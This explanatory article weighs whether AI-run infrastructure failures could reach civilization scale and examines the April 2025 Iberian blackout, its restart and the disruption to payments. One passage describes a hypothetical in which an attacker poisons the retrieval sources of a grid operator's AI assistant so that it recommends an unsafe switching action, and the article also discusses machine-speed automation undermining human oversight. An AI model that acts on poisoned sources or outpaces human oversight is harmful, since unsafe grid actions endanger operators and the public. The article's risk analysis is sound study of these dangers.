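# Whether failures of automated infrastructure could reach civilization scale

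## What would count as civilization scale, and what each side assumes

Critical infrastructure consists of the systems a society needs to function, such as electricity, water, communications, payments, transport and health care. These systems fail regularly. Storms bring down power lines, software faults stop payments, and a fault in one place sometimes spreads far beyond it. So far every such failure has stayed limited, and people have repaired the damage or lived through it. Operators are now using artificial intelligence to help run these systems. Researchers disagree about whether failures would stay limited if AI ran much more of the infrastructure, a few companies supplied most of that AI, and problems spread faster than people could respond. Part of the disagreement is about words, since writers use "catastrophe" and "collapse" for anything from a flooded city to human extinction.

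### How infrastructure fails

*SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI security from the Australian research agency CSIRO, defines critical infrastructure by what its disruption would do to public safety, economic stability, national security or essential services. A city's water utility is an example, because hospitals and the fire brigade would soon struggle to operate if its pumps stopped. Governments turn this idea into lists of sectors. *Globally Critical Infrastructure* (Kallenborn and Willis, 2025) compares the American list of 16 sectors with the European Union's 11, and cites a review of 194 countries that found published assessments for only 100. Energy, transport and communications are on nearly every list, while food and water appear less consistently.

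A cascade is a failure that causes further failures in the parts or systems that depend on whatever failed first. For example, a power line overheats, sags into a tree and shuts off, and its current shifts to neighbouring lines, which then overheat too. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the reliability rules for the continent's grids, uses the word more narrowly. Its definition, as given in ps-wiki's *Cascading*, covers only an uncontrolled, successive loss of grid elements that cannot be kept within an area predetermined by studies.

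In a common-mode failure, several systems fail at once because they share a flaw, a supplier or a condition, without one causing the next. In July 2024, for example, a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike directly crashed computers at airlines, hospitals and banks on the same morning. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, an analysis of how AI failures might grow into disasters, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out that common-mode failures and cascades can occur together, but that simultaneous failure alone does not demonstrate a cascade. Operators can stop a cascade by cutting the link along which it travels, but this does not help against a shared flaw, which only variety among the systems can protect against.

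A tightly coupled system has little slack or delay, so trouble in one part reaches the next before anyone can act. A power grid stores little energy, so the loss of a large power station disturbs the whole grid within seconds, whereas a postal service can hold letters until a closed road reopens.

Accounts of large blackouts repeatedly describe two remedies that grid operators use, load shedding and the black start. Load shedding means deliberately cutting off some users to keep the rest of the grid running. On a winter evening when demand exceeds supply, for example, an operator may switch off one district after another for an hour each. A black start restarts a dead grid from the few power stations that can start without outside electricity. For instance, the staff of a hydroelectric dam open its gates on battery power and send the first current to a gas-fired plant, which needs it to run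 its pumps and fans.

### A ladder of severity

Kallenborn and Willis judge whether infrastructure matters globally by the intensity, geographic extent and duration of the harm its failure would cause, and they stress that the three interact. If the satellite positioning system failed completely for a fraction of a second, hardly anyone would notice. But permanently reducing the capacity of the Suez or Panama canal by a quarter would do immense economic damage, even though most ships would still get through.

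Sociologists of disaster also consider who remains to help, which engineers tend to leave out. After Hurricane Katrina, E. L. Quarantelli, founding director of the Disaster Research Center at the University of Delaware, distinguished catastrophes from disasters in *Catastrophes Are Different from Disasters*, an essay for the Social Science Research Council. In a catastrophe, by his definition, nearby communities cannot help and most everyday functions stop together. The 1985 Mexico City earthquake was a disaster; it destroyed less than two percent of the city's housing, and people who lost their homes moved in with friends and relatives. The 1994 Northridge earthquake in Los Angeles was also a disaster, and that afternoon 12,000 people went to the horse races as usual. Hurricane Hugo, in contrast, destroyed or badly damaged more than 90 percent of the homes on St. Croix, so residents could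 not move in with relatives nearby. After Katrina, the small towns of southern Mississippi would normally have expected help from New Orleans, the nearest big city, but the hurricane had devastated it too.

Together, these criteria give four measures: how many people a failure affects, how long it lasts, how many services it takes away, and whether intact regions can still send help.

| Level | People affected | Duration | Services lost | Who can still help |
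|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local outage | A district or a town | Hours | One, with backups running | Everyone around it |
| Disaster | A city, sometimes a country | Hours to about a week | One or two, others impaired | Neighbouring towns and regions |
| Regional catastrophe | An island, a region or a small country | Weeks to many months | Most, at the same time | Distant regions and other countries |
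| Continental failure | Hundreds of millions | Months to a year or more | Most, at the same time | Other continents, themselves short of what they used to import |
| Civilization-scale failure | Much of the world | Longer than stocks last and repair can wait | Several essential ones | Few or none |

The boundaries between the rows are matters of judgment, and an event can rank high on one measure and low on another. A nationwide blackout that ends by the next morning affects many people but ranks low on every other measure. The last column probably deserves the most weight, because every large recovery so far has relied on places that still worked.

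### Where published definitions draw the line

Some definitions of the worst outcomes use death tolls. In *Climate Endgame*, a paper on extreme climate change, Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) define global catastrophic risk as the probability of losing 25% of the world's population, together with severe disruption of global critical systems such as food, within years or decades. A smaller category, decimation, starts at 10%. With a little over eight billion people alive, these thresholds are roughly two billion and 800 million deaths. They describe the thresholds as "partly arbitrary" and say that history has some precedent for a 10% loss but none for a 25% loss. In *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk*, Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues (2025) consider 10% a useful reference point but do not insist on it, and they treat the collapse of global society and human extinction as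 subcategories of global catastrophe.

Whether a loss of that size would be permanent is a separate question. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) uses the same 10% threshold, taken from a forecasting tournament, and suggests that such a loss would probably not be enough to permanently change humanity's course.

Other definitions focus on what stops working. *Toward a General Theory of Societal Collapse* (2018) quotes Jared Diamond's definition, a drastic fall in population or in political, economic or social complexity, over a considerable area and for a long time. Under this definition, a society can collapse without most of its members dying. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* describes a steep decline in a society's capacity to perform essential functions such as providing food, housing and security, with a threshold below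 which basic function is gone. The loosest wording is in the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, where Congress in 2022 defined global catastrophic risk to cover any event able to "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". The same provision includes the systemic failure of critical infrastructure among the consequences that qualify a threat as catastrophic.

The functional definitions fit infrastructure better than those based on death tolls. Deaths would come after the services failed, and their number would depend on stored supplies, repairs and outside help, so a death toll would identify the event too late to be useful. A civilization-scale failure is therefore best understood as the loss of several essential services across much of the world, for so long that societies cannot feed, govern or repair themselves.

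Such a failure might still be recoverable. Sienicki and Sienicki define civilizational collapse as a large and persistent decline in the organizational, technological, economic and institutional capacities that sustain global civilization, and propose no numerical threshold for it. Irreversible collapse is the narrower case in which people survive but the capacity for a viable civilization never returns. A collapse can last for centuries and still be recoverable, and recovery need not restore present-day institutions or technology. A failure to recover by some date does not prove that a collapse is permanent. Proof would require an account of why every realistic route to recovery had closed. Irreversible collapse has no row of its own on the ladder because none of the four measures, taken during the event, can distinguish it from a very bad collapse that later generations repair.

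Whether a collapse counts as existential also depends on the definition. The U.S. Code limits existential risk to human extinction, so it would exclude a permanent collapse with survivors. Most philosophers who use the term would include such a collapse.

### From a failure to a catastrophe

Sienicki and Sienicki try to move from a documented fault to a ruined world more slowly than much writing on the subject does. They distinguish three endpoints: human extinction, irreversible civilizational collapse, and permanent human disempowerment, in which people lose for good any meaningful influence over civilization's course. Infrastructure failure bears most directly on collapse. Extinction would need some further mechanism that reached scattered survivors, many of whom depend little on modern services, and disempowerment could happen while infrastructure still worked.

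For the routes that pass through a catastrophe they set out a sequence, which in plainer words runs as follows:

1. An AI system, or people using one, sets off a hazardous process.
2. The process has serious effects in the physical or social world.
3. The effects spread on a large scale.
4. Attempts to intervene fail.
5. The result is a civilization-scale catastrophe.
6. Efforts to preserve or rebuild what matters fail.
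7. The loss becomes permanent.

Each of the six transitions needs its own argument, because evidence for one is not evidence for the next. Stages may happen at the same time, and a real event may start partway through the sequence.

A scenario in Thapa and colleagues illustrates the test. A transmission company uses an AI assistant that retrieves manuals and incident notes. An attacker tampers with one of those sources, and during a crisis the assistant recommends a switching action that looks correct but is unsafe. A tired operator accepts the recommendation, and the action puts neighbouring systems under stress. Other automated tools reuse the same false information, and the staff lose time working out what happened. The scenario is plausible, and it explains the first two transitions, part of the third, and why intervention might be slow. It does not explain why intervention would fail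 altogether or why the trouble would spread overseas.

A long chain of events is less likely than its individual stages suggest. If, for illustration, each stage had an even chance of following the one before it, a hazardous process would end in a civilization-scale catastrophe one time in 16 and in a permanent loss one time in 64. Multiplying the probabilities is valid even if the stages are related, provided each probability is conditional on everything that has already happened. The worried side can respond that seemingly separate safeguards may rely on the same communications or institutions and so fail together. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a loop in which a communications failure hampers emergency coordination, which delays repairs and prolongs the failure. Where such loops are strong, the later stages may be much more likely than they would look in isolation.

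The paper puts the accounting in a short formula. Write C for a civilization-scale catastrophe, E for reaching any of the three endpoints, and Q for the probability of avoiding all three once the catastrophe has occurred. Then

P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C).

The last term covers losses that occur without a catastrophe, such as gradual disempowerment. With invented figures, a 2% chance of catastrophe and a 95% chance of avoiding permanent loss afterwards give a 0.1% chance of an existential outcome through catastrophe. If better safeguards prevent mostly the milder catastrophes, those that remain will be worse on average, so Q will fall even though the world has become safer. Sienicki and Sienicki offer a way to sort evidence but no estimates of their own.

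### What customer-hours count and what they miss

The usual unit for comparing blackouts is the customer-hour, one electricity customer without power for one hour. By this measure, the largest blackout that the research firm Rhodium Group could identify in *The World's Second Largest Blackout* (2018) followed Typhoon Haiyan, which struck the Philippines in 2013. Rhodium estimated the loss at about 6.1 billion customer-hours, using government statistics, academic papers and news reports, and filled the gaps with restoration times from better-documented blackouts. It did not count power lost to destruction in war.

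If the entire United States went without electricity for a year, the loss would be about 1.43 trillion customer-hours, some 235 times the loss from Haiyan. This multiplies the 8,760 hours in a year by the 163,741,126 customers listed for 2024 in *Number of Ultimate Customers Served by Sector, by Provider*, a table from the EIA, the federal energy statistics agency. The round figure of 160 million customers, which fits 2022, gives 1.40 trillion customer-hours and a ratio of 230. The comparison is slightly mismatched because Rhodium treats a customer as a household, while the American total includes shops and factories. Homes alone, about 143 million of them, would lose 1.25 trillion customer-hours, still more than 200 times the loss from Haiyan.

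This does not mean 200 times the harm, because the same number of customer-hours can describe very different outages. Haiyan's 6.1 billion customer-hours equal about 37 hours without power for every customer in the United States, or a full year without power for some 700,000 of them. The first would be frightening, but most people would get through it with what they had at home. The second would empty a large city. On a smaller scale, India's short blackouts of 2012 and Puerto Rico's months-long blackout after Hurricane Maria had customer-hour totals within about a quarter of each other.

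Counting the hours lost is misleading because it gives every hour the same weight, while harm depends on how long stocks last. If a hospital has four days of diesel for its generators, a three-day grid outage is expensive and tiring for staff, but patients on ventilators may die in the first hours after the fuel runs out. A hundred such hospitals cut off for three days lose 7,200 hospital-hours in total, perhaps without any deaths. One hospital cut off for 300 days loses the same number, but it would close long before the outage ended. The same applies to water stored in towers and medicine stocked in pharmacies.

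These stocks also depend on one another. Electric pumps refill the water towers, and the tankers that bring diesel fill up at depots that also need power. Once a blackout outlasts the shorter-lived reserves, the services that would have replenished the others begin to fail too. A failure that began in one sector then becomes more severe on the third measure, the number of services lost.

Food follows a slower version of this pattern. *Simulating Potential Yield If Industry Is Disabled* (Mörsdorf, 2021) modelled a worldwide loss of industrial inputs to farming. Yields of four major crops fell by 10–30% in the first year and by 34–43% once fertilizer and fuel had run out, with the worst losses in industrialized regions. *Assessing the Impact of Catastrophic Electricity Loss on the Food Supply Chain* (Blouin, Herwix and colleagues, 2024) also found that harm could grow with a longer disruption,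 in a model of the United States. After a cyberattack on the grid, fair distribution of food might prevent famine. A high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, produced by a nuclear explosion far above the ground, can wreck electrical equipment. Recovery from one could take a year, and famine could become widespread. Both papers model events that have never happened, and their exact percentages are less reliable than the finding that losses jump between the early and late phases. For past blackouts, excess deaths are a better guide to harm than customer-hours. They are the number of deaths above what the period would normally have brought, whatever cause the certificates give.

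### The two positions

Those who expect failures to stay limited, with or without AI, rely on five premises:

1. Every infrastructure failure on record has stopped short of civilization scale, whatever its cause.
2. Infrastructure consists of many physically separate systems, with different equipment and owners, and most faults cannot cross the gaps.
3. People can repair what breaks, bring in parts and crews from elsewhere, and run much of the equipment by hand in the meantime.
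4. People in an emergency mostly cooperate, so social order outlasts the loss of services.
5. Owners and governments pay heavily for failures, so they have reasons to add safeguards and to correct mistakes.

The best-known proponent of this view is Sean Lawson, a communication scholar who used the history of blackouts and disasters to argue against "cyber-doom" scenarios. Grid planning comes close to assuming the second premise, since the NERC definition of cascading presupposes that engineers can define in advance the area within which a failure should stay. On repair, *Non Food Needs if Industry is Disabled* (Abdelkhaliq, Denkenberger and colleagues, 2016) found that even after a global electrical failure, nearly everyone's needs for water, health care and transport could be met in the short and medium term, though it identifies food as the harder problem. Decades of fieldwork support the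 fourth premise. According to the SSRC essay, citizens very seldom panic and neighbours help one another, in catastrophes as in disasters. The essay also says, though people who cite it approvingly sometimes omit this, that organizations do worse in catastrophes, where they assess the situation more slowly and agencies share information less well.

Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022) gave a related warning about climate risk in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, replying to Kemp and colleagues that history also shows dangers in overemphasizing the likelihood of calamity.

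The opposing side accepts most of the record and doubts that it will continue. Its premises are these:

1. Operators in many sectors will run the same few AI models, so that a single flaw can strike all of them together.
2. A handful of companies will supply the models, the computing and the updates, and organizations that used to fail independently will come to depend on them.
3. Automated systems will act, and react to one another, faster than people can understand what is happening.
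4. Staff who no longer run equipment by hand will lose the skill, and the fallback on which repair depends will go with it.
5. The record is too short to show rare events, and it comes from a world in which AI controlled very little.

Thapa and colleagues hold most of the technical version of this position. They warn that a compromise in the AI supply chain can create a common-mode risk across otherwise independent organizations, and that decisions at machine speed can make human oversight ineffective. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's systemic environmental risks, connects the first two premises: concentration among a few providers makes technical infrastructure uniform, which exposes otherwise unconnected sectors to correlated failure. Arnscheidt and colleagues make the broader claim that much of the risk of global catastrophe comes from how hazards and vulnerabilities interact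 within the interconnected global system itself. David Manheim has similarly argued that a more complex world may also be more fragile. Sienicki and Sienicki do not fit clearly on either side. They describe most of the mechanisms on this second list, including the loss of the knowledge needed to operate without AI, but they put the burden of proof on anyone who claims that the mechanisms add up to a catastrophe.

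The two sides disagree most directly about whether physical separation keeps failures local. Two water companies a thousand miles apart share no pipes, which the first side takes as a strong reason to expect a failure at one not to spread to the other. The second side argues that distance protects neither company from a shared flaw if both have handed control of their operational technology, the computers and controllers that run pumps and valves, to AI agents built on the same model. An AI agent is a system that carries out multi-step tasks by acting on other software or equipment. How much a shared flaw matters depends on how much control the AI actually has and on whether staff could take over by hand.

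The two sides also read the historical record differently. If the yearly chance of a civilization-scale failure were 3%, there would still be about a one in twenty chance of a century without one. A century without such a failure makes a yearly risk much above 3% hard to believe, but it is not enough to distinguish a risk of 1% from one of 0.001%. To support a lower estimate, the first side has to explain why past failures stopped where they did and show that the same causes would still operate.

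## Spain and Portugal, April 2025: a fast, wide blackout that ended within a day

At 12:33 p.m. on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all their electricity. Power Peak Digest's *Spain-Portugal blackout 2025* (2025) puts the lost demand at 25.6 gigawatts (GW) in Spain and 5.9 GW in Portugal. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's high-voltage grid operators, set up a 49-member expert panel to investigate, led by engineers from Austrian and Hungarian operators that the blackout had not affected. The panel published its final report in March 2026. Its summary, ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), calls the blackout the most severe in the European system in over 20 years.

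The blackout was a disaster on the ladder of severity, wide but short. *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), a commentary from the UK Energy Research Centre (UKERC), puts the population of the two countries at nearly 60 million and the longest outages at about 17 hours. Even if each of those people had been a separate customer without power for the full 17 hours, the loss would have been about 1 billion customer-hours, a sixth of the estimate for Typhoon Haiyan.

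### A morning of high voltage

Grid operators mainly watch frequency and voltage. Frequency is the number of times alternating current cycles each second, 50 in Europe, and it falls across the whole connected grid when consumption exceeds generation. Voltage is the electrical pressure at a particular place. It depends largely on reactive power, which moves back and forth between generators and the electric and magnetic fields of the equipment without doing useful work. A surplus of reactive power raises voltage, and equipment that absorbs it lowers voltage. Long high-voltage lines absorb reactive power when heavily loaded and produce it when lightly loaded, so voltage tends to run high on mild, sunny days when people use little electricity from the main grid.

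At 12:30 on April 28, renewables supplied 82% of the electricity generated in mainland Spain, according to the Government of Spain's *Non-confidential version of the report of the committee* (2025). Only 11 large thermal plants required to help control voltage were running, fewer than on any other day that year. A plant in the south had become unavailable the evening before, and Red Eléctrica, which runs Spain's high-voltage grid, had arranged for a replacement to run only until 9 a.m.

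From 12:03, power and voltage across the peninsula swung about once every second and a half for almost five minutes. Red Eléctrica's *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025) attributes the swings to a probable control fault at a single solar plant in the province of Badajoz. A slower oscillation followed at 12:19, in which Iberia swung against the centre of the European grid. The Spanish and French operators responded with a protocol they had agreed in advance, switching on extra lines, reducing exports, and fixing the direct-current link between the countries at a constant 1 GW towards France.

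These measures stopped the oscillations but left the lines more lightly loaded, which raised the voltage. Because voltage had dipped during the swings, operators had also disconnected several shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power. They reconnected five between 12:26 and 12:28. They also asked a gas plant in Andalusia to start up, which would take an hour and a half, but the grid collapsed about seven minutes later.

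### Twenty-seven seconds

From 12:32 the voltage rose at an almost constant rate. At the Olmedilla substation it went from 413 to 428 kilovolts (kV) in 57 seconds, on a network designed for 400. Spain had only about 58% of its shunt reactor capacity connected, and staff switching the reactors by hand could not connect the rest in time. The panel's final account and its earlier slides, ENTSO-E's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025), describe what happened next.

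| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00–12:32:57 | Small generators across Spain disconnect, about 525 megawatts (MW) in all |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer in Granada disconnects 355 MW of wind and solar |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW of solar disconnects in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 MW of wind and solar disconnects in five provinces, bringing the total to 2.5 GW |
| 12:33:19 | Iberia falls out of step with the rest of continental Europe |
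| 12:33:21 | The last alternating-current lines to France and Morocco open |
| 12:33:24 | The Iberian grid collapses, and the direct-current link to France stops |

The trip in Granada should not have happened, because the high-voltage side of the transformer was at 417.9 kV, well below Spain's upper limit of 435 kV. Red Eléctrica suspects that the transformer's adjustable ratio was still set for the low voltages of a few minutes earlier, so when voltage on the main network rose quickly, the voltage on the plants' side went too high. A protection relay, a device that opens a switch when a measurement crosses a set threshold, then disconnected everything behind it. The owner told the government's committee that the relay was set correctly and had worked properly.

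Each disconnection raised the voltage in two ways. The lost plants no longer absorbed reactive power, and the lines that had carried their output now carried less power and so produced more reactive power. Relays at other plants then detected the higher voltage and disconnected those plants too. Just after 12:33:18, one plant recorded 443.8 kV, more than the rules require generators to withstand except during a brief surge. From then on, disconnecting was the expected response, and the cascade sustained itself.

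ENTSO-E's scale for classifying incidents is poorly suited to this kind of failure because it counts high voltage as a violation only after more than 30 seconds. Spanish voltage was above 110% of normal for 16 seconds, according to an extract from the final report reposted in March 2026 on the blog Licencia Creative Commons. The overvoltage that brought down two national grids therefore does not appear on the scale as a voltage violation.

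### Why cutting demand did not help

Automatic load shedding responds to falling frequency. As generators disconnected, Iberia drew increasing power from France, up to 3.8 GW, until the two systems fell out of synchrony. Frequency on the peninsula then fell quickly. At 49.5 Hz the defence system began switching off the pumps that move water uphill for storage, which accounted for about 2 GW of demand. Between 49 and 48 Hz it cut off customers in six blocks, and the frequency passed all six thresholds in about 1.5 seconds.

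The Spanish plants were disconnecting because voltage was too high, and load shedding pushed it up further by taking more load off the lines. In an ordinary shortage, shedding might have saved the grid by reducing demand to match the smaller supply. Red Eléctrica says that it spread the voltage problem into the northern half of the country, while the government's committee says only that it likely made matters worse. After the last block of customers was cut off, voltages were still more than 20% above normal, so plants would have continued to disconnect even if supply and demand had balanced. To halt the cascade, Spain needed equipment to absorb reactive power faster than the disconnections added to the surplus, and it did not have enough of that equipment running.

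The border defences worked when relays disconnected the lines to Morocco and France. A small area of southern France lost power briefly, but the rest of the European system had no significant disturbance. The Balearic Islands lost their cable connection to the mainland, but local power stations made up the difference and no one was cut off. The peninsula had no comparable internal boundary. Red Eléctrica says the mainland network is so densely interconnected that its protection systems could not have isolated the affected part and kept the rest stable. The case therefore supports the argument that physical separation limits failures, but only where operators have a link they can cut.

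### Causes and remedies

The panel found no single cause. ENTSO-E's president, Damian Cortinas, called the blackout "a perfect storm of multiple factors" (Euronews, 2026), most of which concerned voltage control. Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to the electricity they generated, whatever the voltage. Many could have responded to voltage, but Spanish rules neither required nor allowed it. The conventional plants that were required to respond often absorbed too little reactive power, and they faced no financial penalty for it. Spain also let its 400 kV network run as high as 435 kV, which left little margin before relays would begin to act. Portugal's limit was 420 kV. According to the trade publication Digital Substation, the final report found that at least ten of the disconnections broke the applicable requirements. Many solar installations below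 1 MW also disconnected, and the distribution companies could not monitor their output in real time.

The blackout was a cascade that included a common-mode failure. Each disconnection helped to cause the next, but plants with different owners also behaved alike because the same rule governed them all. People who worry that a shared AI model could make separate companies fail together can cite this blackout as a precedent, although the shared element was a published regulation that engineers could read and change. According to UKERC, Red Eléctrica had already identified the shortfall and was waiting for regulators to approve a new rule.

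Early public debate centred on the amount of solar power and the small number of heavy spinning generators, whose momentum (inertia) slows a fall in frequency. The panel concluded that even much higher inertia would not have kept Iberia's grid synchronised with the rest of Europe's. In the weeks after the blackout, Red Eléctrica began running more plants that control voltage and made solar output change more gradually. According to one company's analysis, which the government's committee cites, voltages became clearly steadier at the same level of solar generation. This comparison cannot separate the effects of the various changes, but it suggests that how operators ran the grid mattered more than the share of solar.

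The parties still disagree about blame. Red Eléctrica stresses that generators failed in their duties, while the government's committee also attributed much of the responsibility to the operator's planning, Enlit World reported. The European panel had no mandate to assign liability, but it made 21 recommendations. According to Digital Substation's summary, these include active voltage control by all generators, a common European voltage range of 380 to 420 kV, checks on relay settings, and a test of every black-start plant at least every three years. The panel also wants defence plans that respond to fast changes in voltage, and it considers the necessary technology already available. Spain may not be a special case, since ENTSO-E investigators also blamed overvoltage for a blackout in North Macedonia, according to Balkan Green Energy News.

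### Phones, roads and emergency calls

*Blackout in Spain* (Castro-Delgado, Azeli and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of the emergency services, based on official information, press reports and testimony from members of a Spanish research network on emergency care. No ambulance service in Spain had a plan for a blackout. Traffic signals went dark, which caused many minor accidents and slowed ambulances. Lifts stopped with people inside, and calls to free them overwhelmed fire and rescue teams. Most petrol stations could not pump fuel, and many shops could take only cash.

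Mobile phones worked only as long as the nearest mast had battery or generator power. Calls to the emergency number, 112, can use any company's mast, but in some areas they still did not connect. Landlines were less of a fallback than they once were, because fibre-optic cable has replaced much of the copper network. Some ambulance services had older radios in reserve, but staff rarely used them and often did not know how. In Asturias, the one region with figures, emergency calls fell slightly, but this is poor evidence that fewer people needed help, because some callers may have been unable to get through.

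Hospitals with generators mostly kept their diagnostic equipment and records running. Patients who relied on medical equipment at home were in greater danger. Oxygen concentrators usually have no battery, and portable ones run for two to eight hours on a charge, so many patients went to hospital to find a socket. At least one person died when a home ventilator stopped.

### How many people died

Authorities confirmed seven deaths in Spain and one in Portugal. Four of these resulted from improvised light, heat or power, a category that includes generator fumes and candle fires. Two groups of researchers estimated excess deaths to look for deaths that nobody had linked to the blackout.

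*Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage* (García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) used MoMo, Spain's daily mortality monitor. MoMo draws on 4,128 civil registries covering 94% of the population and uses a statistical model to estimate how many deaths to expect each day. In the three days from 28 April, there were 147 more deaths than expected (95% interval −35 to 330). The day of the blackout had 20 fewer than expected, and the next two days had 84 and 83 more. Since the interval includes zero, chance could explain the three-day total. That total ranked twelfth out of 162 when compared with totals for the same weeks of spring in other years.

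Konstantinoudis and Riou (2026), in *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*, trained Bayesian models on daily deaths in 22 regions across both countries from 2010 to 2024, allowing for temperature, public holidays and COVID-19. They used the most accurate of three models to predict how many people would have died in the week of the blackout if the power had stayed on. They found 167 excess deaths in Spain (interval 28 to 300) over the day of the blackout and the next two days, nearly all of them on the two later days. They detected no excess over the full week. This may be because some very frail people died only a few days earlier than they otherwise would have, or because ordinary variation over the longer period hid the effect.

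The blackout probably did cause more deaths than the official count, most likely by interrupting care, but the size of the excess is much less certain. The two studies count largely the same deaths, so their similar totals are not independent confirmation. Their results also differ on who was most at risk. García-García and colleagues found the largest excess among people aged 65 to 84, while Konstantinoudis and Riou found it among women aged 85 and over.

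Konstantinoudis and Riou detected no excess deaths in Portugal. Their three-day estimate was 6, with an interval from −65 to 73. Portugal has a little over a fifth of Spain's population, so a toll in proportion to Spain's would be about 37 deaths, well within that interval. The result therefore does not show that the blackout caused fewer deaths per person in Portugal than in Spain.

### The restart

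To restore power, staff had to bring in voltage from a neighbouring grid or generate it themselves with a black start. Spain relied first on France and Morocco and added its own black-start plants, while Portugal had to begin with its own black start.

The first line from France was live again at 12:44, 11 minutes after the collapse, according to ENTSO-E (2025). The connection with Morocco followed at 13:04 and a second one with France at 13:35. Meanwhile, several Spanish hydroelectric plants began black starts. Each source fed an island, a small live grid separate from the others. Operators expanded each island by adding generators and customers in matching steps, because too much demand at once would have lowered its frequency and shut it down again. By 15:30 Spain had eight black-start islands running, and in the early evening operators began joining the larger ones. Around half of Spanish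 demand had power again by 22:30. The whole high-voltage grid was live at about 04:00, and 99.95% of demand had returned by 07:00.

Operators had several problems restoring power. Several Spanish plants that were required to start without outside power could not keep running steadily, and joined only after voltage had reached them from another island. The supply from Morocco cut out at 14:34, and operators had to restart the southern island. At some substations, the distribution companies could not operate the switches remotely even after voltage had returned, so they sent crews to operate them by hand.

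Portugal had two black-start plants, the dam at Castelo do Bode and the gas plant at Tapada do Outeiro. PAC World reports that the grid operator called on both within ten minutes of the collapse. The first attempts failed at both plants. One plant started at 16:11 and the other at 17:26, so Portugal had no restored grid to build on for more than three and a half hours. Help from Spain arrived at 18:36, over a line whose voltage had come from France, and the Portuguese high-voltage grid was fully restored at 00:22.

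The quick recovery depended most on the equipment still working. In their accounts of the delays, the investigators mention failed starts, a faulty switch and dead remote controls, but no wrecked lines or transformers that crews had to replace. The relays that spread the failure probably helped, since they disconnected plants before high voltage could damage them. The recovery also depended on two neighbours with power to spare, France and Morocco. Red Eléctrica credits the automatic opening of the border lines with keeping both available for the restart. The Spanish and Portuguese operators also stayed in constant contact, and mild weather made the wait less dangerous.

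The grids collapsed 27 seconds after the first large disconnection, and restoring Spain's high-voltage grid took about 15 and a half hours. A slower collapse might have given operators time to prevent it, since they needed only minutes to connect more reactors and an hour and a half to start another gas plant. But once both grids had collapsed, restarting them would have required the same steps however quickly they had failed. Faster automation, with or without AI, can therefore leave people no time to stop a collapse, but it need not make the outage longer. To prolong an outage, it would also have to damage equipment, bring down neighbouring grids, or leave crews unable to start plants and operate switches themselves.

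## Buying food when card payments stop

The blackout of 28 April 2025 stopped most electronic payments at small shops in mainland Spain. When cards don't work, customers can buy food only if the shop accepts another form of payment. Spain went without normal payments for less than a day, Canada lost its debit network for about a day in 2022, and Ireland managed without its main banks for more than six months in 1970.

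### From the terminal to settlement

According to *Offline payments*, a guide from Sweden's central bank (the Riksbank), a card payment usually involves four parties: the customer, the shop, the shop's payment company (the acquirer) and the bank that issued the card (the issuer). The terminal sends a request to the issuer through the acquirer and a processing company, using a phone or internet connection. The issuer confirms who the customer is, checks the balance and the risk of fraud, and approves or refuses the payment. The money moves later. In Spain, the banks settle what they owe one another the next day, mainly through the national clearing system.

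In *The impact of the 28 April 2025 blackout on Spain's payment systems*, Cremades, Esandi and Pérez (2025) of the Banco de España, the country's central bank, examined how well each step worked.

| Step | What it needs | Backup in Spain on 28 April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Shop (tills, scales, lights) | Mains electricity | Generators at many large shops, seldom at small ones |
| Card terminal | A charged battery | About 24 hours of average use |
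| Connection from shop to issuer | A phone or internet network | A second provider or offline payment at some large shops, neither at most small ones |
| Processors and banks | Electricity and outside networks | Duplicate servers and their own power, but outside connections failed in places |
| Settlement between banks | Electricity and outside networks | Backup systems that kept the service running, with some delays |
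| Cash machine | Electricity and a network | An alternative power source at fewer than 4% |

The weak points were the shops, their connections and the cash machines. In many areas the connections did not come back until two hours after the electricity did. The clearing system and the processors did much better, which Cremades and colleagues attribute partly to rules that require payment systems, but not shops, to keep backups.

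Late in the afternoon, the instant transfer system had trouble with its main and backup communications providers at the same time. A backup provider protects against a fault at the main one, but much less against a blackout that affects both.

The platforms that settle large payments between euro-area banks are in Germany and Italy, far from the blackout, and had no incidents. The power also stayed on in the Balearic and Canary Islands, Ceuta and Melilla, but card spending there by customers of the bank BBVA fell by 7 percentage points. BBVA Research's *El apagón en tiempo real* (2025) attributes part of this fall to lost mobile coverage and to online card terminals hosted on the mainland.

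### What people in Spain bought

CaixaBank Research's *The economic impact of the blackout in detail* estimates that Spanish households spent 34% less than expected on the day of the blackout. The bank's economists compared card use in mainland shops with card use in places that kept their power, and estimated online purchases and cash withdrawals separately. People made up a little over half of the missing spending in the next two days, which left a net loss of 15% of one Monday's consumption. In-person card spending fell by 34% on essential goods and by 52% on leisure, hotels and restaurants.

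BBVA's customers in the affected areas spent 41 percentage points less by card than on ordinary Mondays in April 2024. They then spent 14% more than normal on Tuesday and 37% more than normal on Wednesday. Some of Wednesday's increase was probably holiday shopping, because it was the eve of May Day and none of the comparison Wednesdays came before a holiday.

Cremades and colleagues found a larger fall, 55%, in the value of card payments from noon to midnight, compared with 7 April. Their figure is larger partly because the two commercial banks counted the whole day, including a normal morning. Card payments fell by 63% at supermarkets and 46% at petrol stations, but by only 35% in a category that combines large retail chains and food. At small shops the number of payments dropped by more than 80% at the worst moments, while large shops had almost as many as usual in the early afternoon.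 Some large shops gained customers from others that had closed. Many people could therefore still buy food by card if they could reach a large shop with a generator.

None of these datasets records cash payments, a serious gap in a country where 57% of people used cash every day in 2025 (González Constán, 2026, *How do we pay when the power goes out?*). CaixaBank's economists had to infer cash spending from withdrawals, which fell by 34% on the mainland. But most cash machines were not working, and shoppers could still spend the notes they already had. The economists accept that shop sales may have fallen less than their figures suggest.

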